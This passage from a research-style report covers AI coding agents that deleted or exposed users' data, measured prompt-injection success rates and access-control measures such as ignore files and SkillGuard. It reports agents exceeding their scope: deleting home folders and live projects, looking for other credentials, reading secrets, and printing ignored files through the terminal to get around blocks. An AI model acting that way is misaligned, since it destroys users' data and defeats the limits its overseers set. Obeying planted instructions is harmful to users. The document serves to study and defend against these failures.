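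This is the best documented of the accidents, because the hosting company, Railway, confirms the request, the token and the recovery in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). But Railway's records can't show why the agent sent the request. The explanation comes partly from the agent, which wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of such details. When asked why it did something, a model writes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, which doesn't record what caused the action.

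### Two home folders in August 2026

A Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It was using Unix-style paths on a Windows computer and seems to have mistaken the user's real home folder for the misplaced backup. It deleted everything in the folder. The only source for this account is the pseudonymous user.

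The other case began with a full disk. In *Bad news*, Guillemot (2026) describes asking Claude Fable for a way to give each agent its own temporary space and clear it later. Anthropic's safety classifier twice switched the session to a different model, the second time to Opus 4.8. Opus noted that a link in the temporary folder could cause a clean-up to delete files elsewhere, so it wrote a script meant to delete only temporary files. To test this limit, it told the script to delete Guillemot's home folder, and the script failed to reject the command.

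Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of 700 GB, including a week's work. Many of the files were also on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments on the disk. Tom's Hardware suggests that the change of model may have contributed, but a single incident can't show that the original model would have chosen a safer test. The account comes only from Guillemot, but the session logs survived, so someone else could in principle check it.

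### The folder links of September 2026

The largest reported deletion by file count, about 48,000 files, happened after a developer asked Claude Code to update a mirror, or second copy, of a project on Windows. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files it found there.

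The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were live project files. The agent warned the developer only after the script had finished. The deletion also damaged the project's local Git history beyond recovery, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the loss, and the account is harder to check because the original Reddit post had disappeared by 25 September, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*.

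### Passwords read during a code review

Accidents can expose data as well as destroy it. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding agent couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The agent also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The exposed secrets included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

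The main evidence is again an agent's own admission. "Leaked" may also mean something less serious here than in an attack, because a password that enters a session reaches the model's provider and perhaps some logs, but not necessarily a stranger. The owner should still replace it.

Secrets also leak when someone publishes them with the code. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) cites GitGuardian's finding that AI-assisted commits in 2025 leaked secrets at about twice the human rate. The comparison doesn't show that the agents caused the difference, because people who use agents may be less experienced or work on different kinds of projects.

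### How to tell an accident from an attack

An attacker has manipulated an agent if text or code the attacker supplied led to the harmful action. Anthropic lists four causes, according to gu-log's (2026) summary: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a model pursuing its own goals, which Anthropic had not observed in practice. Only prompt injection requires an attacker, and the final command doesn't show which cause led to it.

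Suppose an agent empties a project folder after reading a setup guide that says to clear the folder first. The agent acts the same way whether the guide's author meant a different folder, which would make the deletion an accident, or a stranger added the line to cause harm, which would make it an attack.

The most useful record is a complete session log, with everything the model read and every tool request in order. Investigators can use it to tell whether the harmful step followed the user's request, text from an outside source, or neither. A command history alone would record the deletion but not what led to it. The log has to include the full text of web pages and issues, because their authors can change them later.

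If the step did follow an outside passage, the investigator needs to know who wrote it and when. Git history can show this for a project file. For an issue, the investigator can check the account that posted it, and for an add-on, the exact version installed. Some files have no such history, which is why Forever Security could not say how the planted AGENTS.md file had reached its customer's Downloads folder. Intent can remain uncertain even when the author is known, because the author may have made an honest mistake.

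Without these records, a case often stays unresolved. In *Auto deleted files* (FinDevAI), a user of Cursor's forum complained that the agent had deleted 900 of a project's 1,024 files. A Cursor staff member offered to investigate and asked for the request's identifier and parts of the transcript, but the user had already repaired the damage and didn't want to go back to the conversation. The deletion was probably an accident, since most such reports show no sign of an attacker, but nobody can rule out a planted instruction.

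Deletion can also destroy the evidence. The September script damaged the Git history that would have shown earlier changes, and Guillemot's session logs survived only by luck. A team that wants to investigate such cases should send its logs somewhere the agent can't delete them.

### Whether attackers have destroyed files this way

As of 5 December 2026, no public attack in the five threat classes shows an attacker destroying a real user's files by steering an agent. The Amazon Q release came closest, but its deletion instruction never reached the agent. Cato CTRL's skill ran ransomware, but only in a demonstration, and the skill's script did the damage without steering the model.

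Attackers may have little reason to delete files, since they can profit from stolen credentials but usually not from deletion. The public record may also be incomplete, because a victim who lost the session log along with the files would probably report an attack as an accident.

### Why access limits should work better against mistakes

In an accident, nobody is rewriting the settings or disguising a command to get past the rules. As gu-log points out, blocking a dangerous action also works regardless of what led to it.

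The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying this happened most often when Codex had full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. OpenAI gave no rates for the different modes, so the reports don't measure how much a sandbox helps. But a sandbox that blocks writing to the home folder would stop this mistake.

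Advisory declarations are still weak. Crane says both Cursor's built-in instructions and PocketOS's project rules warned against destructive actions. The rule the agent later quoted was about Git commands, so it didn't strictly cover a storage volume. An enforced rule with the same wording would have had the same gap.

An agent can also get around a limit without an attacker. At PocketOS, the agent looked for another credential when one failed. In the November case, the agent read the environment variables when a file was missing. A limit therefore has to cover every route to the data.

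| Case | Access limit that could have helped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token that works only in staging | The broad token was already on the computer |
| Backup of a home folder | Reading allowed there, writing only to the backup folder | Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows |
| Guillemot's clean-up script | Deletion only in the temporary folder | The limit has to check where links lead |
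| 48,000 files | Read-only access to the live project during the update | The developer would have to change the limit for this one task |
| Exposed passwords | Starting the agent without those environment variables | Rules about files don't cover them |

In the September case, a rule that allowed deletion in the mirror but forbade it in the live project could still have missed a junction that appeared to be inside the mirror. Claude Code's file rules might also have missed the agent's script.

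Mounted drives cause a similar problem. In July 2026, the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru, used Claude Code to clear a cache in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post based on the user's report, says that a quoting mistake made the command delete the whole system. The deletion spread to the computer's Windows drives because WSL2 had them mounted as folders. The post calls this an escape from a sandbox, but WSL2 normally gives Linux programs access to those drives, and a virtual machine protects only the files that programs inside it can't reach.

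File rules also couldn't have limited what PocketOS's token allowed at Railway. Crane complains that every Railway token had full power. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that its token page didn't make the choice clear. A token for staging alone would have protected the production database. As Abdelwahab describes them, though, project and workspace tokens aren't limited to one kind of operation, so Crane still had a point about wanting a token that could only manage domains.

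### Backups and reversible deletion

Access declarations can't fully protect files that the agent has to edit, so those files need a recent backup that the agent's account cannot change or delete. Git doesn't provide this if the only copy of its history is in the project folder, as the September case shows. Pushing the project to a remote service helps if the agent can't erase the history there. Automatic copying alone may spread the damage. FinDevAI reported that the deletions had also reached the production server through GitHub.

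Recovering files afterwards is much less reliable. Guillemot was lucky that fragments of his work existed in many places. At the Mythic Society, recovery tools found the names of deleted files but not their contents, because the solid-state drives had already cleared the space. The CyberSec Guru reports that the society permanently lost about 15 percent of its archive, including the only photographs of some heritage sites. The society then spent about $18,000 on better storage and off-site backups.

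Reversible deletion makes recovery easier by keeping deleted data for a while. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a person deleted them on its website, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface and a delay for deleted backups. Abdelwahab says the backups had only looked unavailable to PocketOS, which suggests that Crane's fear of losing them was mistaken.

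A delay helps only if someone notices in time and the agent can't cut it short. On a personal computer, deletion commands usually bypass the recycle bin, so the user needs a backup or a snapshot (a saved state of the disk) for the same protection.

Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a message to the owner's phone. Prisma, which makes database software, already does something similar: when it detects an agent, it refuses to run its most destructive commands until a person consents. It says this isn't enough and prefers designs in which nobody can start such an action. Detection could miss an unfamiliar agent, and people tend to approve prompts.

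Safety checks can also prevent an agent from stopping a deletion. According to The CyberSec Guru, Claude Code tried to stop the deletion at the Mythic Society, but its safety classifier twice blocked the attempt as interference with running work. The deletion continued for about four minutes, until the user shut down WSL2 by hand.

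## Controlled tests of how often agents obey planted instructions

Laboratory tests can measure an attack's success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent obeys the planted instructions. Incident reports can't show this rate because they rarely count failed attacks. Published rates for coding agents range from zero to 100 percent, depending on the agent and model, how hard the attacker tried and which protections were on.

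### An early baseline with two editors

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results of the test with 314 planted instructions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. In each test, the agent had up to three minutes to tidy a project whose rule file contained one of the instructions. The researchers let the agents run any command without approval and ran each test once, so the results are rates per attempt with no added safeguards.

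An attack counted as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the purpose of the planted instruction, even if the command didn't finish the job. A program judged the matches using a generous rule that could accept a partial match. Two researchers then checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the program right in 99.1 percent of them. They also found that the agent had carried out the whole action in 89.6 percent of the successful attacks.

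On the same project, Cursor obeyed 83.4 percent of the planted instructions when it selected the model automatically and 69.1 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Copilot obeyed 52.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 41.1 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed more often in Cursor than in Copilot, so the program around the model affected the rate.

The rates also varied with what the instruction asked for. These are the results for Cursor with automatic model choice, across five projects:

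| What the instruction asked for | Category in MITRE ATT&CK | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the computer | Discovery | 255 of 280 (91 percent) |
| Gathering data | Collection | 77 of 100 (77 percent) |
| Finding passwords and keys | Credential access | 133 of 195 (68 percent) |
| Sending data out | Exfiltration | 25 of 45 (56 percent) |
| Damaging or disrupting the system | Impact | 83 of 100 (83 percent) |

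Instructions to send data out had the lowest success rate of the eleven categories in the study, but that rate is based on only nine instructions. Between two and seven worked, depending on the project.

The study does not give a separate rate for deletion. The nearest category, Impact, also includes other kinds of disruption, and deleting a file to hide an intruder's traces belongs to a different category. The 83 percent is therefore not the chance that an agent will delete a user's files, but it does suggest that these agents were no more reluctant to cause damage than to read data.

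The developer's request made little difference to whether the attacks succeeded. Liu and colleagues tried 20 of the planted instructions with five different requests, and between 15 and 19 succeeded each time. The attacker's wording mattered far more. When they phrased the same 20 instructions in five ways, the number of successes ranged from none to 19. The headline rate of up to 84 percent therefore applies to one effective phrasing, and a careless attacker would have succeeded much less often.

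Liu and colleagues also tested whether blocking terminal commands would be enough. They changed the instructions to make the agent put the harmful command in the project's own code, and it did so in 277 of 314 tests. An approval prompt for terminal commands might not prevent the harm, because a developer could later run that code in ordinary work. Running the program in a sandbox could still limit the harm.

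In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead looked for at least one complete attack on each of eight unnamed coding agents. Without any user approval, they ran commands through five of the agents and stole data through four. These counts don't measure how often an attack on those agents would succeed.

### Older and newer releases of the same agents

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack through an installed MCP server on six agents. A 2026 revision repeated the test on newer releases of five of them, leaving out Copilot because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions.

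In these tests, the user made a harmless request for a maze game. The attacker controlled the server's description of its tool and the answers the tool returned, and used both to steer the agent. An attempt succeeded if the agent called its command tool to download and run the attacker's script. Each combination of agent and model got up to ten attempts. These are also rates per attempt, but the agents kept whatever safeguards each product had.

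The attack worked at least once against all 25 combinations of older agents and models, with an average success rate of 73 percent. The newer results vary much more. The table gives successes out of ten, with two numbers where a column covers two models:

| Agent | Older release, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Newer release, same two models | Newer release, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Newer release, GPT-5.5 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
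|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 6, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cursor | 10, 10 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cline | 10, 10 | 9, 10 | 0, 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Windsurf | 6, 9 | 5, 10 | 0, 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Trae | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0 | 10 |

The researchers also ran the older models in the newer releases, which makes it possible to separate the agent's effect from the model's. With the two older Claude models, successful attacks in Claude Code and Cursor fell from 33 of 40 to 3 of 40. Both agents had started showing the model only the tools' names at the start, instead of every tool's full description. The attack relied on the malicious tool's description to make the model call that tool. Cline and Windsurf had made no comparable change, and successful attacks in them went from 35 of 40 to 34.

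Changing the model had just as large an effect. In the newer releases of Cline and Windsurf, successful attacks fell from 34 of 40 with the older Claude models to none with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

In tests by Xie and colleagues, the two newest Claude models resisted the attack in every agent. This contradicts their claim that agents without the change to tool descriptions, which they call "the decisive defense layer", remain exposed "regardless of the backend", meaning the model. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro support a weaker claim, that an agent's design can protect users when the model doesn't. Gemini obeyed the planted instructions in all 30 attempts in Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but in only three of ten in Cursor.

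Zero successes in ten attempts also doesn't rule out a substantial success rate. An attack that succeeds 26 percent of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. The eight zeros for the newest Claude models are stronger evidence together, since they cover about 80 attempts. But those attempts all tested one attack, which depended on text that hiding the descriptions removed. Another attacker might get the tool called some other way.

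Three attacks adapted from standard benchmarks did far worse against the same agents. None succeeded in more than 10% of attempts on any combination, even those where the researchers' own attack always worked. A test that used only those three attacks would have made nearly every agent look safe.

One of the older results also shows the difference between advice and enforcement. In Claude Code, a second model checked commands and correctly flagged the attacker's command as unsafe. But it only returned a warning to the main model, which treated it as a false alarm and ran the command.

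### Where the 85 percent figure comes from

Many discussions of prompt injection cite a success rate of more than 85 percent. The figure comes from a January 2026 review by Maloyan and Namiot. They use it for two different results, both from other researchers' tests.

In the abstract, the figure is the success rate of adaptive attacks against "state-of-the-art defenses". An adaptive attacker studies a particular defence and keeps changing the text until it gets through. The review takes these results from Nasr and colleagues, who automated the search with methods such as random search, reinforcement learning and gradient descent, the last of which normally requires access to a model's internal workings. Such attacks take much more effort than posting one issue with planted instructions and waiting.

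The review's table covers six defences that try to detect planted instructions. Adaptive attacks got past them at rates from 78 percent, for Model Armor, to 93 percent, for Protect AI's detector, while the rates first reported were all below 12 percent. The average under adaptive attack is about 86 percent, which fits the abstract, although two of the six rates are below 85 percent. Elsewhere, the review cites the same work for success rates above 90 percent against twelve defences.

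The other result comes from MCPSecBench, a set of 17 types of attack on agents that use MCP. According to Maloyan and Namiot, more than 85 percent of these attacks compromised at least one platform. An attack that worked on one product and failed on all the others would count towards that figure, so it doesn't measure how likely an attack on a given agent is to succeed. In their conclusion, they apply the figure to all the attacks they identified, although it comes from a single benchmark of 17 types.

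Neither result measures how often a coding agent obeys an ordinary planted instruction, and neither applies to sandboxes or deny rules, which don't need to recognise the attacker's text. The figure is best treated as a reason not to rely on a detector that nobody has tested against a determined attacker. Tenet Security's figure for false error reports is also 85 percent, but it is a separate result.

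The review is also unreliable on the earlier test of Cursor and Copilot. It lists data exfiltration as the most successful type of attack, at 84 percent, and persistence (lasting access to a computer) as the least successful, at 41 percent. In the original study, exfiltration had the lowest rate, 55.6 percent, and persistence reached 62.7 percent. The review's figures seem to be the range across editors, models and projects, mislabeled as a range across types of attack.

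### Recent rates for Anthropic's models

AI companies publish test results for a new model in a system card. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reviewed the June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41 percent against Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against the older Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. Digital Applied doesn't say whether the rates are per attempt or per scenario, or whether Anthropic had added safeguards.

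In the card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the newest of the three models compared, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on coding safety tests. Mythos 5 did have the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

Safeguards can change a rate a great deal. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview, gives figures for agents that operate a web browser or a whole computer. These aren't coding tests, but they show how much the conditions matter:

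| Test | Model | Success rate | What the rate counts | Added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Fable 5 | 0.41 percent | Unclear, with 200 attempts per scenario | Unclear |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Opus 4.8 | 2.09 percent | Unclear, with 200 attempts per scenario | Unclear |
| Operating a computer | Mythos Preview | 0.39 to 0.43 percent | Single attempts | Not stated |
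| Operating a computer | Opus 4.6 | 17.8 to 20 percent | Single attempts | Not stated |
| Operating a browser | Mythos Preview | 0.68 percent | One of 148 cases | None |
| Operating a browser | Mythos Preview | 0 percent | Attempts per case not stated | Yes |
| Operating a browser | Opus 4.6 | 80.41 percent | Attempts per case not stated | None |
| Operating a browser | Opus 4.6 | 7.43 percent | Attempts per case not stated | Yes |

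Without safeguards on either model, the rate of obeying planted instructions falls from 80 percent for Opus 4.6 to under 1 percent for Mythos Preview. Safeguards reduce the Opus 4.6 rate to about 7 percent, so comparing that figure with Mythos Preview's rate without safeguards understates the difference between the models.

The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs counted each attempt separately and found no successes in 720. It included auto mode's classifier as a safeguard, so the result describes the model and classifier together. The result is also compatible with a small remaining risk, because if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4 percent would produce no successes about one time in twenty.

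Anthropic has updated its models since June, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 0.41 percent rate may not apply to these newer models.

These results also don't cover other companies' models. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obeyed in 3 of 40 attempts with the newer agents, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed in 33 of 40. Those tests were independent of the model makers, but they used a different attack and older models, so their rates can't be ranked against Anthropic's 0.41 percent.

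### How a small chance grows with repeated attempts

If an attack has a 1 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore about 63 percent. For *n* independent attempts that each have a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

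It therefore matters whether Fable 5's 0.41 percent is the success rate per attempt or the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked. If it is the rate per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56 percent of the time, rather than 0.41 percent. The rate per attempt seems more likely, because a share of scenarios that small would require a test with at least 240 scenarios.

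Real attempts aren't independent, though. If one of 100 planted texts always works and the others never do, the average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and one who tries each text once is certain to succeed, but the formula gives 63 percent in both cases.

The results from Xie and colleagues resemble this example more than a series of coin tosses. Across 18 combinations of newer agents and newer models, the average success rate was 26 percent, but in 15 of the 18, the attack either failed every time or worked every time. Repeating it against an agent that always resisted would probably achieve little, and the average doesn't show that some agents always obeyed.

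Attackers can also learn between attempts, as Tenet's attacking agent did from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Defenders who notice an attack can lower the chance of success by deleting the planted file or repairing the agent. However, if an attacker practises on their own copy of the agent, defenders can't notice the failed attempts, and the victim may face only the version that worked.

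The same dependence affects groups of users. If 100 developers use the same agent, model and settings, a planted text that works on one developer's agent will probably work on many. An average success rate of 1 percent could then mean that most planted texts harm nobody, while an occasional one harms nearly everyone who receives it.

### What success rates say about real attacks

Every agent in a laboratory test reads the planted text, but most agents in ordinary use may never encounter any. The number of successful attacks depends on how many agents read hostile text as well as how often they obey it. At an 84 percent success rate, a file read by ten agents would steer about eight of them. At 0.41 percent, a web page read by 10,000 agents would steer about 41. Better models therefore reduce the total harm only if the number of agents reading hostile text doesn't grow faster than the success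 rate falls.

Real attacks can also fail for ordinary reasons, as in the Nx attack, where some agents failed because users were logged out or had no credit left. Researchers remove such obstacles before a test, so their success rates may be higher than an attacker would get on the first try. A skilled attacker may still do better than the measured rates, because Liu and colleagues removed openly hostile wording from their instructions but used no advanced methods of disguise.

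The tests make some explanations of real incidents more believable. For example, they support the view that an attacker could realistically have got in through Cline's issue-sorting agent, though they can't show that the intruder did.

No public case shows an attacker destroying a real user's files by steering an agent. This is unlikely to be because the agents of 2025 refused, since in these tests they obeyed damaging or disruptive instructions 83 percent of the time.

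A success rate doesn't measure how often people are attacked. Measuring that would require counting the planted instructions in a representative sample of real sessions, including instructions the agent ignored. Agent makers are in the best position to do this, but they would need users' permission to examine private code and conversations.

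## How well access declarations are written and enforced

Even the newest models may occasionally obey a planted instruction, so what an agent can access still matters. An access declaration gives little protection if its author describes the access wrongly, or if the model or program that should apply it fails to. Researchers have tested for both problems.

### What skills declare and what they can do

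*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares what skills declare with what their files would let them do. It covers 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub, scanned in July and August 2026. It excludes the most popular skills, which others already examine closely, and skills that nobody uses.

A language model read every file in each skill and listed the kinds of access it found evidence of, such as running shell commands or contacting the network. The researchers compared this list with the skill's allowed-tools field, which in most agents pre-approves tools but does not limit them. The comparison covered five kinds of access but left out passwords and environment variables, which the field has no way to declare.

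Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 declared any tools:

| Declaration compared with the skill's files | Skills | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted some access, listed nothing unnecessary | 300 | 39 percent |
| Listed unnecessary access, omitted nothing | 147 | 19 percent |
| Did both | 157 | 20 percent |
| Matched | 166 | 22 percent |

59 percent of the declarations understated the skill's access and 39 percent overstated it. Skill authors mostly omitted shell commands and network access, and mostly overstated file reading.

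Of the declarations on the ClawHub marketplace, 88 percent understated the skill's access, compared with 31 percent on the skillsmp marketplace. About three quarters of all the understated declarations came from ClawHub, so a sample with a smaller share of ClawHub skills could have given a much lower overall figure.

The model may also have misjudged some skills. The researchers ran nearly every skill once in a sandbox, and the results give the model's judgements some support. In these runs, 91 of the skills with declarations used at least one of the five kinds of access, and 54 of those used a kind they had not declared. But most runs had no control, so some of this activity may have come from the agent. Three of the researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner.

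Pandey and colleagues cite several earlier scans. Gao and colleagues measured how often the allowed-tools field appears in 41,662 skills. In June 2026, the Skill-Lock project compared declared shell access with observed shell use in 17,065 skills. Another study examined access that the allowed-tools field cannot express, and found that 127 of 1,218 sampled skills collected environment variables and 52 reached credentials.

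### Why phone apps ask for too much

Pandey and colleagues cite studies of Android apps, browser extensions and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant in which developers typically made the opposite mistake, asking for more access than they needed. They attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so asking for too little breaks the app, while a skill usually works the same way whatever its author declares.

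A phone app's declaration requests access, while a skill's allowed-tools field usually requests access without approval prompts. An understated list can mislead a reviewer who takes it as complete, but it doesn't show that the author was hiding anything. An author who lists only file reading may be keeping the prompts for shell commands as a precaution. An overstated list is a more direct risk because it removes prompts for tools the skill doesn't need.

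Pandey and colleagues suggest that a marketplace or an independent assessor, rather than the skill's author, could work out each skill's access from its files, sign the result and tie it to that version. They haven't built such a system, and it could miss some access, but it could still help reviewers decide where to start. In their sample, 628 skills met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, which is few enough to check by hand.

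### Ignore files in seven coding tools

The open-source project aiignore-cli has rated how reliably seven coding tools keep an agent away from files the user has excluded. Its README, which appears in Pkg Stats' *aiignore-cli*, gives these ratings:

| Rating | Tools |
|---|---|
| High | JetBrains AI |
| Medium | Claude Code, Windsurf, Aider |
| Low | Cursor, Gemini CLI |
| None | GitHub Copilot, which has no ignore file for individual developers |

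The README doesn't name the testers, describe their method or give the versions they tested. The project also has its own program to promote, which writes these files for developers. The project's ratings need support from the tools' own documentation or from other users.

AI Productivity's *Most AI Coding Tools Fail Basic File Exclusion Tests, Report Finds* reports that with most of the tools tested, an agent could print an excluded file through the terminal. Claude Code was the only one whose rules also blocked such commands. This fits Anthropic's documentation, although a script can still open the file. Copilot's exclusions are available only to an organisation's administrators, and they don't apply when Copilot works as an agent or from the command line.

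JetBrains's high rating is relative to the other tools and does not mean that files are guaranteed to be safe. JetBrains says in its documentation that its agent Junie asks for explicit approval before it views or edits a file listed in .aiignore, so the file's safety depends on the user's answer. The README also describes terminal commands as a weakness that all seven tools share.

Cursor's low rating has better support, since its own documentation describes the gap for terminal commands. *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user's thread on Cursor's forum, describes a February 2026 version that blocked the file-reading tool and sometimes the terminal, but still let the agent's search tool show the contents of ignored files. A reply confirmed that this was a bug.

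Models also differ in how they react to a blocked file. In another thread on the forum, *Security/Privacy issue*, a user asked six models to make a change that involved an ignored login form. Composer 1 couldn't read the file and wrote an example file to work from. The other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, tried to print the file through the terminal. No attacker was steering the five, and they tried to get around the block only to finish the task. Whether they succeeded depended on whether the user had pre-approved commands that print files. This is one user's report, and newer models may behave differently.

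### Thirteen file names

One objection to ignore files is that there are too many kinds. The Docs.rs documentation for *llmignore*, a software library, lists 13 file names. Their rules also differ, and only 11 of the 13 formats let a user make exceptions to a pattern.

Some of these files do nothing, such as .claudeignore, which the list marks as unofficial and Claude Code doesn't read. daily.dev's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets*, a summary of an article in The Register, describes complaints from developers who had listed their password files in .claudeignore, but Claude Code could still read them. Other files may not work as described. The library's documentation says .geminiignore supports exceptions, but the aiignore-cli README says they are broken.

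Many developers may also expect .gitignore to stop an agent from opening the files it covers. Docker's agent leaves those files out of its listings and searches but can still open them. Docker reasons that .gitignore is mostly for clutter such as build output, while its own .agentsignore is for secrets.

Like the .agentignore proposal, the library offers a single shared format, .llmignore, which adds another file name to the list. The aiignore-cli project instead generates the right file for each tool, and can make an automated build fail if a tool has no protection. This helps a team that forgets a file when it switches tools, but it can't add enforcement that a tool lacks. For Copilot, aiignore-cli can offer only a written guide.

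### Written rules and unauthorised changes

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models follow written rules when nobody is attacking them. The agents handled customer service for a simulated bank and had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything in the bank's records. The researchers counted the tasks in which an agent made a change before verifying the customer's identity, and they call such a change an unauthorised write.

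Five models each worked through 97 tasks, with and without three skill files that explained the bank's procedures in ordinary language. The researchers either gave the agent the documents it needed or made it search for them, which produced ten combinations of model and setting. The skill files significantly reduced unauthorised writes in three of the ten:

| Model and setting | Tasks with an unauthorised write, no skill files | With skill files |
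|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, documents supplied | 41.7 percent | 15.6 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, agent searches | 12.5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, agent searches | 14.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| Qwen3.5-Flash, documents supplied | 10.4 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Three other models, both settings | About 10 percent or less | No significant reduction |

The written rules helped where a model often acted too early without them. The other models already verified most customers before acting, so they had less room to improve. Early actions fell most for Haiku with the documents supplied, but the share of tasks it completed correctly also fell, from 25 to 16 percent.

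The measured rate of rule-breaking depends partly on which model plays the customer. In an earlier version of the experiment, with GPT-4o-mini as the customer and documents supplied, the skill files seemed to cut Qwen's rate from 32.0 to 11.3 percent. When the researchers repeated the test with a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, as the customer, Qwen's rate without skill files was only 10.4 percent, and the files made no significant difference. The researchers think the weaker simulated customer did less to move the identity check along, so the agent more often reached a change before completing the check.

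The researchers also tried two ways of enforcing the rule with a program. The first moved each conversation through fixed phases, such as verification and execution, and gave the model only the tools for the current phase. This should have prevented early changes, but the program sometimes got the phase wrong. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro as the agent, unauthorised writes occurred in 4.4 percent of tasks, about the same as with no program, and task success fell from 46 to 20 percent.

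The second program ignored phases and stopped any change the model requested before verification. None of the 467 changes in that test went through before verification, as expected from a check that sees every request. The more informative result is that the agent still completed 49 percent of its tasks. The average cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents. The researchers tested this program only with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which seldom broke the rule anyway, so Haiku might have lost more time or completed fewer tasks.

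A coding agent could use the same kind of check for a rule that no list of files can express, such as requiring a named person's approval for every release. The program would need a reliable approval record that the agent couldn't write.

### How SkillGuard turns a manifest into permissions

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, built a system that enforces what a skill declares. Each skill comes with a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it needs and whether to allow each one, deny it or ask the user. A permission can have conditions, such as applying only inside the project folder. SkillGuard runs through the agent's hooks, so the agent program itself doesn't have to change. It works in five steps:

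1. When a session starts, SkillGuard loads the default permissions for the workspace.
2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions from the skill's manifest.
3. Before each tool request, it translates the agent's name for the tool into a general permission, such as reading a file or posting to the web.
4. It checks that permission and its conditions, then allows the request, blocks it or asks the user.
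5. If the request is a shell command, a second agent reads the command and any project scripts it refers to, and lists the permissions they would need. SkillGuard checks these as well, and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

In one test, an attacker's version of a skill for editing Word documents included an extra step, presented as a backup, that sent the document to an outside server. The second agent found that the script would post to the web. The manifest didn't list permission to do that, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

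The fifth step covers scripts that Claude Code's deny rules would miss, but it relies on a model to predict what a script will do. The second agent would have little to examine in a script that downloads its real commands when it runs, like the one in 0DIN's demonstration.

### What SkillGuard stopped and what it cost

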